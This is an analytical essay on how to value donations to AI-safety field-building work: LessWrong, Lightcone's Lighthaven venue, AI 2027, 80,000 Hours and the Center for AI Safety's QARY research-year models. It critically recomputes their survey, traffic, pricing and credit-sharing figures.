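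Lightcone also warns that volunteers do most of the work at SPARC and that the $9 leaves out the value of their time. LessWrong's figure likewise leaves out the time of its writers, who either work for free or are paid by other organisations. If their time was worth as much as the site's own budget, the cost per point was $92, slightly more than the figure for 80,000 Hours. Some of them would have written something anyway, so not all of that amount should count as a cost of LessWrong, but leaving it out makes any organisation that depends on unpaid writers look more cost-effective than it is.

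The site's archive raises a similar problem. Lightcone's team inherited about eight years of posts when it relaunched LessWrong in 2017. The survey had separate rows for the old site and the new one, but someone who read a 2010 post on the new site in 2018 could reasonably have credited either.

The figure of $46 per point may overstate LessWrong's cost. Rose thinks that most of the effects in the survey happened between 2015 and 2018, and the relaunched site existed for only about the last year of that period. If Open Philanthropy counted its spending up to 2020, some of the money was spent too late for its effects to appear in the survey, and the real cost per point was lower.

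### The 2023 survey and mentions per $1 million

The 2023 survey had about 350 respondents. Open Philanthropy again asked about a long list of named influences, then asked each person for their top four. The results it shared with Lightcone were counts rounded to the nearest five. 80,000 Hours had 125 mentions, university groups 90, the EA Global and EAGx conferences 70, and Open Philanthropy 60. Yudkowsky's writing had 45, the rest of LessWrong 40, and Lightcone's other work 15. If everyone answered the question, about 36% of respondents put 80,000 Hours in their top four, and about 11% included LessWrong apart from Yudkowsky's writing.

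Lightcone Infrastructure divided some of these counts by its estimates of what each project spent between 2020 and early 2023. It left out Open Philanthropy because it considered that count an artefact of the survey, and Yudkowsky because it had no sensible cost figure for him. The published ratios are slightly inconsistent about the length of the period. For 80,000 Hours, 125 mentions at 6.4 per $1 million imply total spending of $19.5 million, or about 3.3 years at $6 million a year. The same calculation gives 3.6 years for university groups and 3.5 for Lightcone. The last column below uses 3.25 years for all four.

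| Project | Mentions | Estimated cost per year | Published mentions per $1 million | Years implied | Mentions per $1 million over 3.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5 million | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| EA Global and EAGx | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

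The correction increases Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours from 6% to 15%. Rounding in the counts can't explain the whole lead, but other small errors could. Seven fewer mentions would remove it, and so would average spending of $2.7 million a year instead of $2.3 million. The costs are also Lightcone's own estimates, and it describes those for university groups and conferences as guesses.

Splitting Lightcone into two entries may also have helped it. A respondent could use two of their four choices on LessWrong and Lightcone, while someone who valued both the podcast and the careers advice of 80,000 Hours could name it only once. If all 15 people who named Lightcone's other work also named LessWrong, the 55 mentions came from only 40 people, or 5.4 people per $1 million, which is below both 80,000 Hours and university groups.

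Lightcone calls the calculation "an abuse of numbers" and concludes only that the organization is competitive with the best alternatives. That seems about right, since on these figures Lightcone, 80,000 Hours and university groups are too close to rank, and the conferences are some way behind. A mention in 2023 also counts the same whether the influence changed someone's career or came fourth on a short list.

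### Who gets the credit for Yudkowsky's writing

The largest complication in Lightcone's figures is how many of Yudkowsky's 45 mentions to credit to it. Both surveys listed his writing separately from LessWrong, although he published much of it there. Lightcone gets 7.4 mentions per $1 million if none of his are included, 10.4 if half are, and 13.4 if all are, which is about twice as many as 80,000 Hours.

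Lightcone can reasonably be given some of the credit that survey respondents gave Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him more comfortable about polishing and posting dialogues that had previously been private. Yudkowsky also posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, a bleak assessment of humanity's chances, on LessWrong in April 2022. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whom Lightcone Infrastructure quotes, said he would not be surprised if most of the people who entered alignment research over the following year did so mainly because of that post. He based this impression on occasional conversations with newcomers. If he is even half right, much of LessWrong's effect in 2022 would appear in the survey under Yudkowsky's name.

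But MIRI paid Yudkowsky, and Lightcone's budget doesn't include his salary. Many of his best-known essays are older than Lightcone, and keeping old essays online is cheap. Yudkowsky may also deserve some of the credit for helping the 40 people who named the rest of LessWrong. Some of them probably came to the site to read him, and without him there might have been no community there to help them.

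For a donor, it matters which writing would be lost without Lightcone. Essays from 2009 would almost certainly stay online somewhere, so Lightcone deserves little credit for them. It deserves more credit for new posts that Yudkowsky wrote because LessWrong's readers were there to argue with him. The survey's single entry for his writing combines both kinds of writing, so any split of the 45 mentions between them is a guess.

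### People who aren't in the data

Rose acknowledges that the 2020 data are mainly success stories. If a forum draws 20 promising people into the field and puts off another 10, the 20 might be invited to take the survey, but nobody will ask the 10 why they are working on something else.

LessWrong may have put some people off, though the evidence is weak. Respondents more often gave negative ratings to influences associated with rationalism, the movement for better reasoning that grew up around LessWrong, but some of these influences received few negative ratings. The ratings also come only from people who stayed in the field. Negative ratings made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 influences, about what one would expect when a funder chooses respondents because they have done well.

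People who arrived recently are also missing. Open Philanthropy found that two to four years often passed between someone first hearing about effective altruism or related ideas and becoming well enough known for its advisers to suggest them. The 2023 survey therefore probably missed most of the people who became interested in AI safety after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Neither survey contains evidence about Lighthaven, the venue that now accounts for most of Lightcone's spending, because even the 2023 survey came too early to measure it. Nobody seems to have published a similar survey from 2025 or 2026, so the newest figures describe a much smaller field in which people had fewer places to learn about AI risk.

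### What respondents would have done otherwise

A respondent can give LessWrong ten points whether they would otherwise have found the same ideas in a book six months later or become an accountant. Open Philanthropy asked its 2020 respondents whether something else could have replaced the most important factors in their lives, but none of the four metrics subtracts the replaceable part.

Accounting for what would have happened anyway could easily change the ranking. Suppose that 80% of LessWrong's effect and 50% of 80,000 Hours' effect would have happened without them. Counting only the remaining effect, LessWrong's cost per point rises from $46 to $230, and 80,000 Hours' rises from $88 to $176. These percentages are invented, but LessWrong's roughly two-to-one advantage in the published figures disappears if the share of its effect that would not have happened otherwise falls to about half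 the share for 80,000 Hours.

Careers usually have several causes, which makes it hard to add up the credit. Suppose a student reads LessWrong, talks to an adviser at 80,000 Hours and then meets her future employer at a conference. If she needed all three, the field would have lost her whole career had any one been missing, and a donor could truthfully say that each one made the difference. If any one of the three would have been enough, closing just one would have changed nothing, yet she might give the same survey ratings in both cases.

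### Average credit and the next dollar

All of these costs are averages, and the average for university groups is misleading. According to Rose, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact that respondents credited to groups of every kind. A donor who funds a new group somewhere else shouldn't expect the average of 5.5 mentions per $1 million.

LessWrong may have a similar problem. The unpaid writing on the site raises its average impact per dollar, but hiring another programmer doesn't bring in a proportionate number of writers. The grantmaker who ran the 2020 survey suspects that returns diminish faster at LessWrong than at many of Open Philanthropy's other grantees. If the next dollar to LessWrong achieves less than about half as much as its average dollar did, it buys fewer impact points than the average dollar spent by 80,000 Hours, though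 the next dollar to 80,000 Hours may also achieve less than its average.

After reviving LessWrong, Lightcone Infrastructure interviewed users about what was holding their work back. It reports that they increasingly talked about finding collaborators and getting detailed feedback, and that these needs seemed substantially more important than anything a few more website features could fix. From mid-2021 the team put much of its effort into physical space, first an office in Berkeley and then Lighthaven. So by Lightcone's own account, the website had stopped being the obvious use of additional money two years before the second survey found LessWrong to be such good value.

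## Measures of use, attention and willingness to pay

Open Philanthropy's surveys relied on people's memories of what had influenced them, and the later one was too early to cover Lighthaven. Website traffic and venue bookings record what people did, and both are available up to 2025. But to compare them with the cost of a grant, an evaluator has to put a price on a page view or a weekend at the venue, and that price affects the result more than the traffic figures do.

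### LessWrong's traffic

LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025. Google Analytics showed almost twice as many users as in 2024 and about 65% more page views. Lightcone warns that this probably overstates the growth by a factor of two, because AI agents (programs that browse the web on someone's behalf) have made Google Analytics much less reliable. If so, page views grew by about a third. Lightcone still updates its older estimates of the site's value by multiplying them by 1.5, which is closer to the uncorrected growth in page views.

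Even a third may be too high. A year earlier, Lightcone Infrastructure put LessWrong's traffic at around 20 million views a year, so the later figure of 22 million is a rise of only 10%. The comparison is approximate because the earlier number is rounded and the later one leaves out the last weeks of 2025.

Traffic also depends on things a donation can't buy. Many of LessWrong's metrics peaked in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, and then fell. In late 2024 Habryka guessed that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude were referring 15% to 20% of new users to the site. The amount of new content more than tripled in 2025, but much of it broke LessWrong's rules on AI-generated text, so the number of submissions is now a better measure of the moderators' workload than of the site's value.

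Regular users are a better guide than visitors, and there are far fewer of them. In a comment on Lightcone's appeal for 2025, a sceptic estimated that LessWrong cost about $1,000 per person per year. They divided an annual cost of $2 million among 4,000 monthly users, after excluding the half they assumed were students, lurkers or others unlikely to pay. Habryka replied that the graph showed monthly averages of weekly figures, and that closer to 10,000 users logged in each month. With that number and the commenter's other assumptions, the cost falls to $400. It falls to $140 if one counts all 10,000 users and only the $1.4 million that Lightcone budgeted for LessWrong and related online work.

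Facebook earned about $227 per American user in 2023, and Reddit about $22. LessWrong's cost of $140 per user is therefore high for a discussion site, but not extreme. Whether it is too high depends on who the 10,000 users are, since helping a few hundred AI researchers think better can justify a higher cost per user than Reddit could sustain.

### What a page view is worth

The website for *AI 2027* had about 5 million unique users and 10 million page views in 2025. Lightcone estimates the value of this traffic in two ways. Online adverts aimed at the same audience cost about $2 per click, so buying 10 million views would have cost about $20 million. If the website had carried adverts, it would have earned about $2 per 1,000 views, or $20,000 in total.

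The two results differ by a factor of 1,000, although both prices come from the same market. An advertiser pays about $2 to bring one person to its website, while a publisher earns about $2 for displaying adverts a thousand times. If both figures are right, roughly one display in a thousand leads to a click, ignoring the advertising company's cut.

The lower figure is only what an advertiser would pay for space on the reader's screen, which has almost nothing to do with what the reader gets from the text. The higher figure is a replacement cost, which is a fair measure of value when somebody would have bought the replacement. No donor would have spent $20 million on clicks for a scenario about AI. The calculation also prices each page view as a separate click, but visitors viewed two pages on average, so buying 5 million visitors would have cost $10 million.

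80,000 Hours (2025) reports spending $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media adverts and sponsored YouTube videos. The results mostly met its expectations, but an analysis in 2025 suggested that the adverts weren't attracting its most promising kind of user as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Its *Half-year update* reports that visits to its website then fell. This is a good reason to distrust the $20 million figure, since an experienced buyer decided that much of this attention wasn't worth the market price.

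Visitors to *AI 2027* may have been worth more than people who click on adverts. Many presumably came because someone recommended the scenario, and visitors spent about nine minutes each on the site. These differences are a reason to look for a better unit of measurement than clicks.

The same two methods give results that are similarly far apart for LessWrong. In its appeal for 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that adverts would bring in around $40,000 a year, against more than $1 million in costs, and that buying the same attention would cost between $4 million and $40 million. The lower end of that range is based on YouTube, where a view of a 30-second advert costs about 30 cents. LessWrong's readers spent 12 million minutes on the site, or 24 million half-minutes, so the lower end should be $7.2 million. Lightcone seems to have applied the 30 cents to each minute instead of each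 half-minute.

### Hours instead of views

80,000 Hours uses engagement hours, the time people spend on its website, podcasts, videos and books, as a main measure of its reach. Its total for 2024 was 578,733 hours. Before the end of 2025, Lightcone had counted 745,423 hours on the *AI 2027* website, 29% more, and expected the lead to reach 50% by year's end. Lightcone concludes that anyone who thinks 80,000 Hours is a good use of its annual budget, which Lightcone puts at $15 million, should have been willing to pay at least that much for *AI 2027*.

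The cost per hour should be based on the $10.38 million that 80,000 Hours spent in 2024, not the $15 million. Divided by 578,733 engagement hours, that is about $18 an hour, which would make the 745,423 hours on the *AI 2027* website worth $13.4 million. This correction makes little difference, but $18 is a poor estimate of the value of an hour of reading, because the same budget paid for services that don't count towards engagement hours. These included more than 1,300 careers advice calls, 129 searches for job candidates and a job board through which at least 142 people found positions that year. Someone who values 80,000 Hours mainly for its advisers has no reason to pay $18 for an hour spent on a web page.

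Lightcone also says that a large portion of the hours in the 80,000 Hours report came from that organisation's own video about *AI 2027*. That can't be true of the 578,733 hours recorded for 2024, because 80,000 Hours released the video in July 2025. The overlap is in its 2025 figures. By the time of its review, 80,000 Hours had already recorded more than twice its 2024 total (over 1.15 million hours), mostly because of video. Its 34-minute video about *AI 2027* had 5.1 million views by then. If the average viewer watched a quarter of it, viewers spent about 720,000 hours on the video, nearly as many as people spent on the *AI 2027* website.

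In 2025, 80,000 Hours was well ahead of the *AI 2027* website, but much of its lead may have come from people watching its video summary of *AI 2027*. Lightcone reasonably takes the video as a sign that 80,000 Hours considers the scenario worth its audience's time. But a donor who adds up the two organisations' hours and credits them all to the scenario gives the video's makers no credit for their work.

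Mox gives a much lower price for attention from AI safety videos. In advertising a fellowship for people who make them, it claims that each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing, which is 50 cents an hour. The claim is promotional, but videos give donors a third way to buy attention. The table applies each price to *AI 2027* in 2025 and to LessWrong's earlier figures of 20 million views and 12 million minutes (200,000 hours).

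| Price of attention | *AI 2027* website | LessWrong, one year |
|---|---|---|
| Advert income, $2 per 1,000 views | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| AI safety videos, $0.50 an hour | $370,000 | $100,000 |
| 80,000 Hours' spending, $18 an hour | $13.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Buying clicks, $2 a view | $20 million | $40 million |

*AI 2027* cost roughly $750,000, including Lightcone's work and the authors'. LessWrong costs about $1.4 million a year. At the two lower prices, neither was worth its cost, and at the two higher prices, both were worth several times their cost. LessWrong is worth twice as much as *AI 2027* by page views but about a quarter as much by hours.

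The hours for LessWrong look too low. They average 36 seconds per page view on a site known for very long posts. Habryka says he reads LessWrong for about two hours a day, and 275 people reading that much would account for the whole year's total. Either the software misses much of the reading, or most visitors leave immediately and a small group does nearly all the reading.

A price per hour also counts every hour equally. Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch tried to correct for this in AI safety videos by multiplying viewing time by three factors: audience quality, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits the aims of AI safety. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to them, accepts the three factors but objects to starting from viewing time. If the aim is to make people act, a video that a million people watch and forget achieves less than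 one that persuades a thousand to change jobs. 80,000 Hours has a similar doubt about its own growth, because it suspects its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

Lightcone Infrastructure expects most of LessWrong's effect to come from a very few people who make important decisions. It claims that ideas from the site have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Some smaller examples are easier to check. David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of AI systems, has introduced students to the subject with a LessWrong post on a technique called the logit lens. The US vice president has read *AI 2027*. If such readers account for most of the value, the average cost per view is close to useless, because the total value depends on perhaps a few dozen views out of millions. A donor would need to know what those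 few readers did differently as a result, and whether it was for the better (which a later section discusses).

Lightcone states its highest valuation as a trade, without using prices. It says it would trade all the public output of the far more expensive Center for Security and Emerging Technology for the attention that *AI 2027* got. This is a preference, and someone who values semiconductor policy research more than Lightcone does could refuse the trade.

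### Who gets the credit for *AI 2027*

Lightcone claims around 30% of the credit for the attention the scenario received, and attributes the other 70% to Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote it. Lightcone also reports that the AI Futures Project estimates Lightcone's share at closer to 15%.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland says that he and Daniel Kokotajlo began work on AI 2027 in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision, Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts about computing power and security. Alexander spent much less time on it but rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks he was probably a very large contributor to its success. Alexander, however, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing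 AI 2027* that he can't take credit for the forecast or for most of the writing and publicity. The AI Futures Project says on the scenario's website that it made the site with Lightcone.

Counterfactual shares can add up to more than 100% when a project needed more than one contributor. Suppose *AI 2027* had an effect of 100 units and would have had 40 with an ordinary website. Without Lightcone, 60 units would be lost, and without the authors all 100 would be, because there would be nothing to put on the website. Lightcone can then truthfully claim 60% of the effect and the authors 100%, a total of 160%.

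The Shapley value divides the total among contributors so that their shares add up to 100%. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add when contributors join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Authors add | Lightcone adds |
|---|---|---|
| Authors first | 40 | 60 |
| Lightcone first | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 70 | 30 |

These invented numbers reproduce Lightcone's split. The authors' figure of 15% would require Lightcone to add 30 units when it joins second, which means that *AI 2027* with an ordinary website would have had 70% of its actual effect. If both sides think in these terms, they disagree about whether a plainer website would have reduced the scenario's effect by more than half or by less than a third.

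Lightcone's 30% and the authors' 15% for *AI 2027* may be consistent, because they may measure different things. Lightcone also built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the US Democratic Party. It guesses that its work increased that report's impact by 60% to 70%, and claims about 35% of the credit. With an increase of 65%, the share of the final impact that depends on the website is 0.65/1.65, or 39%, while the Shapley value is half of that, about 20%. Lightcone's 35% is much closer to the first measure. If its 30% for *AI 2027* is also the share that would have been lost without its work, the corresponding Shapley value is 15%, which matches the authors' number. This is only a possibility, because Lightcone assigns the remaining 70% to the others, as if it were dividing a fixed total.

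Shapley values also depend on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose *AI 2027* has five authors who are all indispensable, and each counts separately. Lightcone now adds its 60 units only in the orders where it comes last of six, which happens one time in six, so its share falls from 30% to 10%. Nothing about the website has changed. (The five probably weren't all indispensable, which would put the answer somewhere between the two.)

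A donor needs different measures for different decisions. Suppose *AI 2027* is worth $1 million in total, $600,000 of which depends on its website. If the text is already written and Lightcone asks for $400,000 to build the website, a donor should pay, even though Lightcone's Shapley value is only $300,000. But if different donors fund the text and the website, and each counts everything that would be lost without its own grant, the text's donors would pay up to $1 million and the website's up to $600,000. Together they could spend $1.6 million on something worth $1 million. Limiting each donor to the Shapley value of the part it funds prevents this, but sometimes means turning down a good purchase.

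All of this assumes that nobody else would have built a comparable website. Lightcone says that it knows of no other team that could have, and that many groups have since asked it for similar sites. Those requests show that people admire the result, but they are weaker evidence about what site the AI Futures Project would have had in early 2025 if Lightcone had been too busy. It might have found a good commercial designer. The AI Futures Project paid Lightcone about $100,000, which didn't cover Lightcone's salaries for the time it spent.

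The dispute over credit changes Lightcone's share of the value by a factor of two. At 80,000 Hours' cost per hour, its share is worth $4 million if it gets 30% of the credit and $2 million if it gets 15%. At the price of AI safety videos, those figures fall to about $110,000 and $56,000.

### What clients would pay for Lighthaven

Lighthaven has paying customers, so estimating its value doesn't require advertising prices as a proxy. In 2024, Lightcone set the price for many organisations it already knew by asking each for its willingness to pay, meaning the price at which the organisation would be indifferent between Lighthaven and its next best option. Lightcone then estimated its marginal cost of hosting the event, and the two sides split the difference.

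Lightcone Infrastructure reports that, on average, organisers put the value of an event at about twice its marginal cost. Let c be the marginal cost. The value to the client is 2c, and the price is halfway between c and 2c:

price = (c + 2c)/2 = 1.5c

value/price = 2c/1.5c = 1.33

Lightcone applied this ratio to its projected revenue of $3.1 million for 2025 and estimated a total value of about $4.12 million. The venue cost $3.6 million to run that year, including interest, so this estimate exceeded the cost by about $500,000.

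The figure of 1.33 that Lightcone describes as a multiplier on past donations to Lighthaven is the ratio of value to revenue. The ratio of value to total cost is 1.14. The return is higher for a donor who only has to cover the gap between revenue and cost. On these figures, clients get about $1 million more in value than they pay, and donors need to contribute $500,000 to keep the venue open, so each donated dollar produces about $2 of benefit for clients. This is the most favourable honest reading of Lightcone's data, and it depends on several assumptions.

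The first assumption is that the clients Lightcone asked are typical. Lightcone used this procedure with organisations it already had relationships with, then applied the same ratio to all its clients. If half of the revenue came from clients who would have paid no more than they did, the total value falls to about $3.6 million, which is what the venue cost.

Prices may also have risen. Lightcone said in 2024 that it expected to charge more, because many organisers had raised their estimates of the venue's value after their events. Unless clients' valuations rose in step with prices, a higher price turns some of their benefit into revenue and lowers the ratio of value to revenue below 1.33. If Lightcone took three quarters of the difference in 2025 instead of half, the price would be 1.75c, the ratio would be 1.14, and revenue of $3.1 million would imply a value of only $3.5 million.

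Clients also had a reason to give low answers. Under the 50/50 rule, every extra dollar of value that an organiser reports adds 50 cents to the bill. This incentive and the upward revisions after events suggest that the reported values were too low, at least among clients who behaved like ordinary buyers. However, an organiser who wants Lightcone to survive might name a generous figure and treat part of the price as a donation.

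Willingness to pay also depends on the changing alternatives. At the average ratio, the $1.2 million that MATS paid in 2025 implies a value to MATS of $1.6 million, yet MATS was about to leave. The earlier value may still have been right, because a benefit measured against the next best option shrinks when the client finds a better one.

#### Whose money the clients spend

Most buyers spend their own money, so what they give up is a reasonable measure of what they gain, but many of Lighthaven's clients are charities that spend grants. A charity that pays $50,000 for a venue judges that the venue does more for its work than anything else the money could buy. Lightcone's estimate therefore measures value in donations to its clients, and Lightcone says the venue is worth funding if the organisations that use it are. In the break-even condition, a dollar of this benefit is worth v, the average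 value of the clients' work. A donor who knows of a policy group five times as good as these clients needs a return of $5 per dollar, well above even the favourable estimate of $2.

Grants can also weaken the link between price and value. If a funder gives an organiser $100,000 to spend only on a conference, the organiser has little reason to save on the venue, because it can't use the savings to hire a researcher. The organiser's stated willingness to pay then reflects the size of the grant.

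Some clients aren't in AI safety, such as Manifest, a festival about prediction markets. An AI safety donor may not care about the benefit to such events, but their fees still help to pay for the building. If clients get $1 million of benefit beyond what they pay for and donors contribute $500,000, the venue breaks even for an AI safety donor when half of that extra benefit goes to organisations the donor would want to support. MATS alone accounts for more than a third of the extra benefit if the average ratio applies, so the venue probably met this threshold in 2025. The threshold becomes harder to meet without MATS.

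#### What else the capital could earn

The $22.5 million that went into buying and renovating Lighthaven could have earned a return elsewhere, but the accounts include only the $1 million a year of interest. If that money could have earned 5%, the cost of the capital is $1.13 million a year, which barely changes the result. At 7% it is $1.58 million, which raises the venue's total cost to about $4.2 million, slightly more than its estimated value. The break-even rate of return is about 6.8%.

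Someone deciding whether to keep Lighthaven open should count what the property could be sold for rather than what has been spent on it, because closing it would release only the sale price. A buyer who wants an ordinary hotel might pay little for the meeting rooms and gardens that Lightcone built for conversation. If the property sold for the original $16.5 million, a 5% return would be $825,000 a year, less than the interest already in the accounts. The existing venue therefore looks better than a second one would, since a donor who paid for another campus would have to count all of the capital and could expect the best clients to have a venue already.

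#### Benefits that organisers don't pay for

Attendees' willingness to pay probably leaves out most of an event's benefit to people who don't attend. At a retreat that Lightcone hosted, for example, the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote a widely read story about an AI takeover, partly because other guests said they had trouble picturing one.

Lightcone has one set of figures on this, covering Inkhaven, a residency it ran at Lighthaven in November 2025. The 41 writers each had to publish something every day, and they wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged a score of 50 in readers' votes, against 27.8 for everyone else's, and 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts were theirs. An Inkhaven post was therefore about three times as likely as any other to reach the top 20.

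Lightcone estimates that it lost about $50,000 on Inkhaven, mainly because it couldn't rent out the campus to other clients. That is roughly $240 for each LessWrong post, which is cheap if the posts wouldn't have been written otherwise. But Lightcone attracted people who already wrote well, and some of them would have published good work on their own blogs that month anyway. The votes also measure what LessWrong's readers enjoyed rather than progress on AI safety.

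### Shared software and computing power

Some shared services have close commercial substitutes, which makes them easier to value. Lightcone acts as fiscal sponsor for several small projects, receiving tax-deductible donations on their behalf and handling the accounts. Sponsors usually charge 6% to 12% of donations. Lightcone charges nothing, and the projects received about $1 million through it in 2025, so it saved them between $60,000 and $120,000. The benefit is a little smaller than this if some projects would have gone without a sponsor at that price.

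The S-Process, Lightcone's grantmaking software, has no such market price. Lightcone is confident that the software made over $100 million of grants at least 20% to 30% more cost-effective, and its best guess is that it doubled their value. Even a 20% improvement would be worth $20 million, far more than all the donations Lightcone received in 2025. Lightcone doesn't show how it reached these figures, and only jokes that the proof is too long for the margin. Funders could test the claim by having two groups of evaluators assess the same applications, one with the software and one without, and comparing how the chosen projects turned out.

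The natural measure of shared code's value is the work it saves other users. The EA Forum has run on LessWrong's code since 2019. Rebuilding LessWrong's technical foundations in 2025 took about eight months of staff time, or about $155,000 at the average cost per person in Lightcone's earlier budget ($1.4 million for six people). A second forum that reused the result would save up to that amount, minus the cost of adapting it, and the EA Forum was able to start with an entire site. But free forum software was available elsewhere, so the alternative was probably a plainer forum that cost little to set up. The EA Forum gained the difference in quality between the two.

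The same method suits research tools such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for testing AI models. Download counts are even less informative than page views, because automated systems often reinstall the same package each time they run. Suppose that 100 research teams use a tool and that it saves each team two weeks of work by an engineer who costs $200,000 a year. The saving is about $7,700 per team and $770,000 in all. If 60 of the teams would otherwise have used an equally good free tool, the total saving drops to about $310,000. A funder could replace these invented numbers with real ones by asking the teams.

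The Center for AI Safety provides computing power to other researchers. Computing power has a market price because researchers can also rent chips by the hour. Suppose a shared cluster costs $2 million a year to run and renting the same capacity would cost $3 million. The cluster provides $3 million in value only if the researchers would have wanted all of that capacity at the market price. A doctoral student with no grant would have rented very little, even if her project is excellent, so willingness to pay is a particularly poor guide to the value of her work.

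The funder could also give the researchers the $2 million in cash. They could then rent two thirds as much computing power as the cluster would provide, or rent less and hire an assistant. The cluster is the better gift if a lack of computing power is holding back their work. If some of them are short of time or staff, the cash may do more, even though it buys less computing power.

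## Models that count research-years per dollar

A funder that wants more research can leave prices aside and count how much research a programme adds. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that do this, to help choose between programmes, including several of its own. The models cover field-building programmes and don't include a forum or a venue, though they do include a social event and a workshop, which come close to what a venue does. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* sets out the method for working researchers, and a second set of results covers students.

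### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how AI systems can withstand inputs designed to mislead them.

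Other work converts into QARYs at rates the Center chose. An hour of a professor's time counts as 10 hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. The Center also weights research by topic. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in an AI system, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and topics the Center considers barely relevant to safety get a weight of zero.

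For each participant, the model adds up a career over the 60 years after the programme starts:

QARYs per participant = s × a × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × q(t) dt, from t = 0 to 60

Here s is the weight for the type of researcher and a is the person's ability. The other variables can change over time: h is the share of a full year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for later work and q is the chance that the person is still in AI. The Center runs this calculation once with the programme and once without it. The benefit is the difference between the two results, summed over all participants. Dividing the benefit by the cost in millions of dollars gives QARYs per $1 million.

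In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 average scientists who will all work at full productivity for 60 years. They would all otherwise study something irrelevant to safety, but the programme gives each a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. It therefore adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs per scientist, or 60 in total, which is 600 QARYs per $1 million.

The real models also discount research by 20% for every year of delay. The Center reasons that new research topics often grow exponentially, so early contributors have more influence on their direction. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now is worth about 0.17 of a year today, and an endless career is worth only five years. Some researchers would reject this discount because they expect the most useful safety work to need more advanced AI systems than exist now.

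QARYs count only research, so these models assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. The models therefore can't help anyone choose between a forum and a policy campaign.

### Two events and a contest

The Center compared three programmes for professionals with the cost of funding a researcher directly. Two took place at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The third, the Trojan Detection Challenge, was a contest with cash prizes.

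| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist works for only one year but adds 84 QARYs, because the Center assumed someone ten times as able as average who moves from an irrelevant topic to trojans, which it values ten times as much as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two factors gives 100, and the discounts reduce this to 84. An average scientist who moved to adversarial robustness at the same salary would add 0.84 QARYs, or 1.7 per $1 million. Comparisons between the Center's figures and ordinary research-years need to account for this factor of 100.

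The social does so well mainly because it was cheap, at about $15 a head, but also because it attracted many professors. About 310 people came, and after weighting they counted as 680 scientists. If everyone had counted equally, the benefit would have been roughly 70 QARYs instead of 150.

The Center also modelled a cheaper workshop, identical except for $75,000 less in prizes. It would cost $35,000 and add 250 QARYs, or about 7,000 per $1 million. The last $75,000 of the real workshop's budget bought only 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. That is still almost nine times as many QARYs per dollar as funding the scientist. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* warns that socials are hard to scale, so spending $1 million on them would not buy 29,000 QARYs.

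These costs leave out the cost of NeurIPS. The guests had already travelled to the conference at someone else's expense, so the Center only had to pay for an evening. A venue like Lighthaven has to pay for its building, and its clients have to pay to bring people there. To match the scientist's 170 QARYs per $1 million, Lighthaven would need to add about 610 QARYs a year on its 2025 budget of $3.6 million, the same as four of these socials. A venue that hosts researchers for much of the year should manage this easily if the estimate for the social is right, but there is good reason to doubt that estimate.

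### Where the 150 QARYs come from

A reader who ran the published code found that the social raised the average relevance of guests' research from 0.206 to 0.2574, on a scale where adversarial robustness is 1. Multiplying the increase of about 0.051 by 680 weighted guests gives 35 QARYs a year. The published total of 150 QARYs implies that the effect lasts the equivalent of 4.3 years after all discounts.

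The increase comes from one line of code, (0.2 × 3 + (2/10) × 100), divided by 400 guests. The reader took this to mean that 103 people each gained 0.2. But in replies elsewhere the modellers described multiplying the chance that people work on each topic by that topic's relevance, which suggests the 100 is a relevance score. On that reading, 97% of the benefit comes from a guess that the social moved one fifth of one researcher to a topic 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. If it moved one fiftieth of a researcher instead, a difference no follow-up of 400 guests could detect, the estimate falls from 29,000 to about 3,700 QARYs per $1 million.

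The same reader was surprised that a social could be worth half a QARY per guest, or six months of an average scientist's work. The Center counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a guest. The reader also noticed an apparent mistake in the code, which divides by 400 guests but simulates about 312. If 312 is right, the benefit should be about 28% higher. Another reader couldn't find the scientist's tenfold ability anywhere in the code, although the figure of 84 only makes sense if the calculation includes it.

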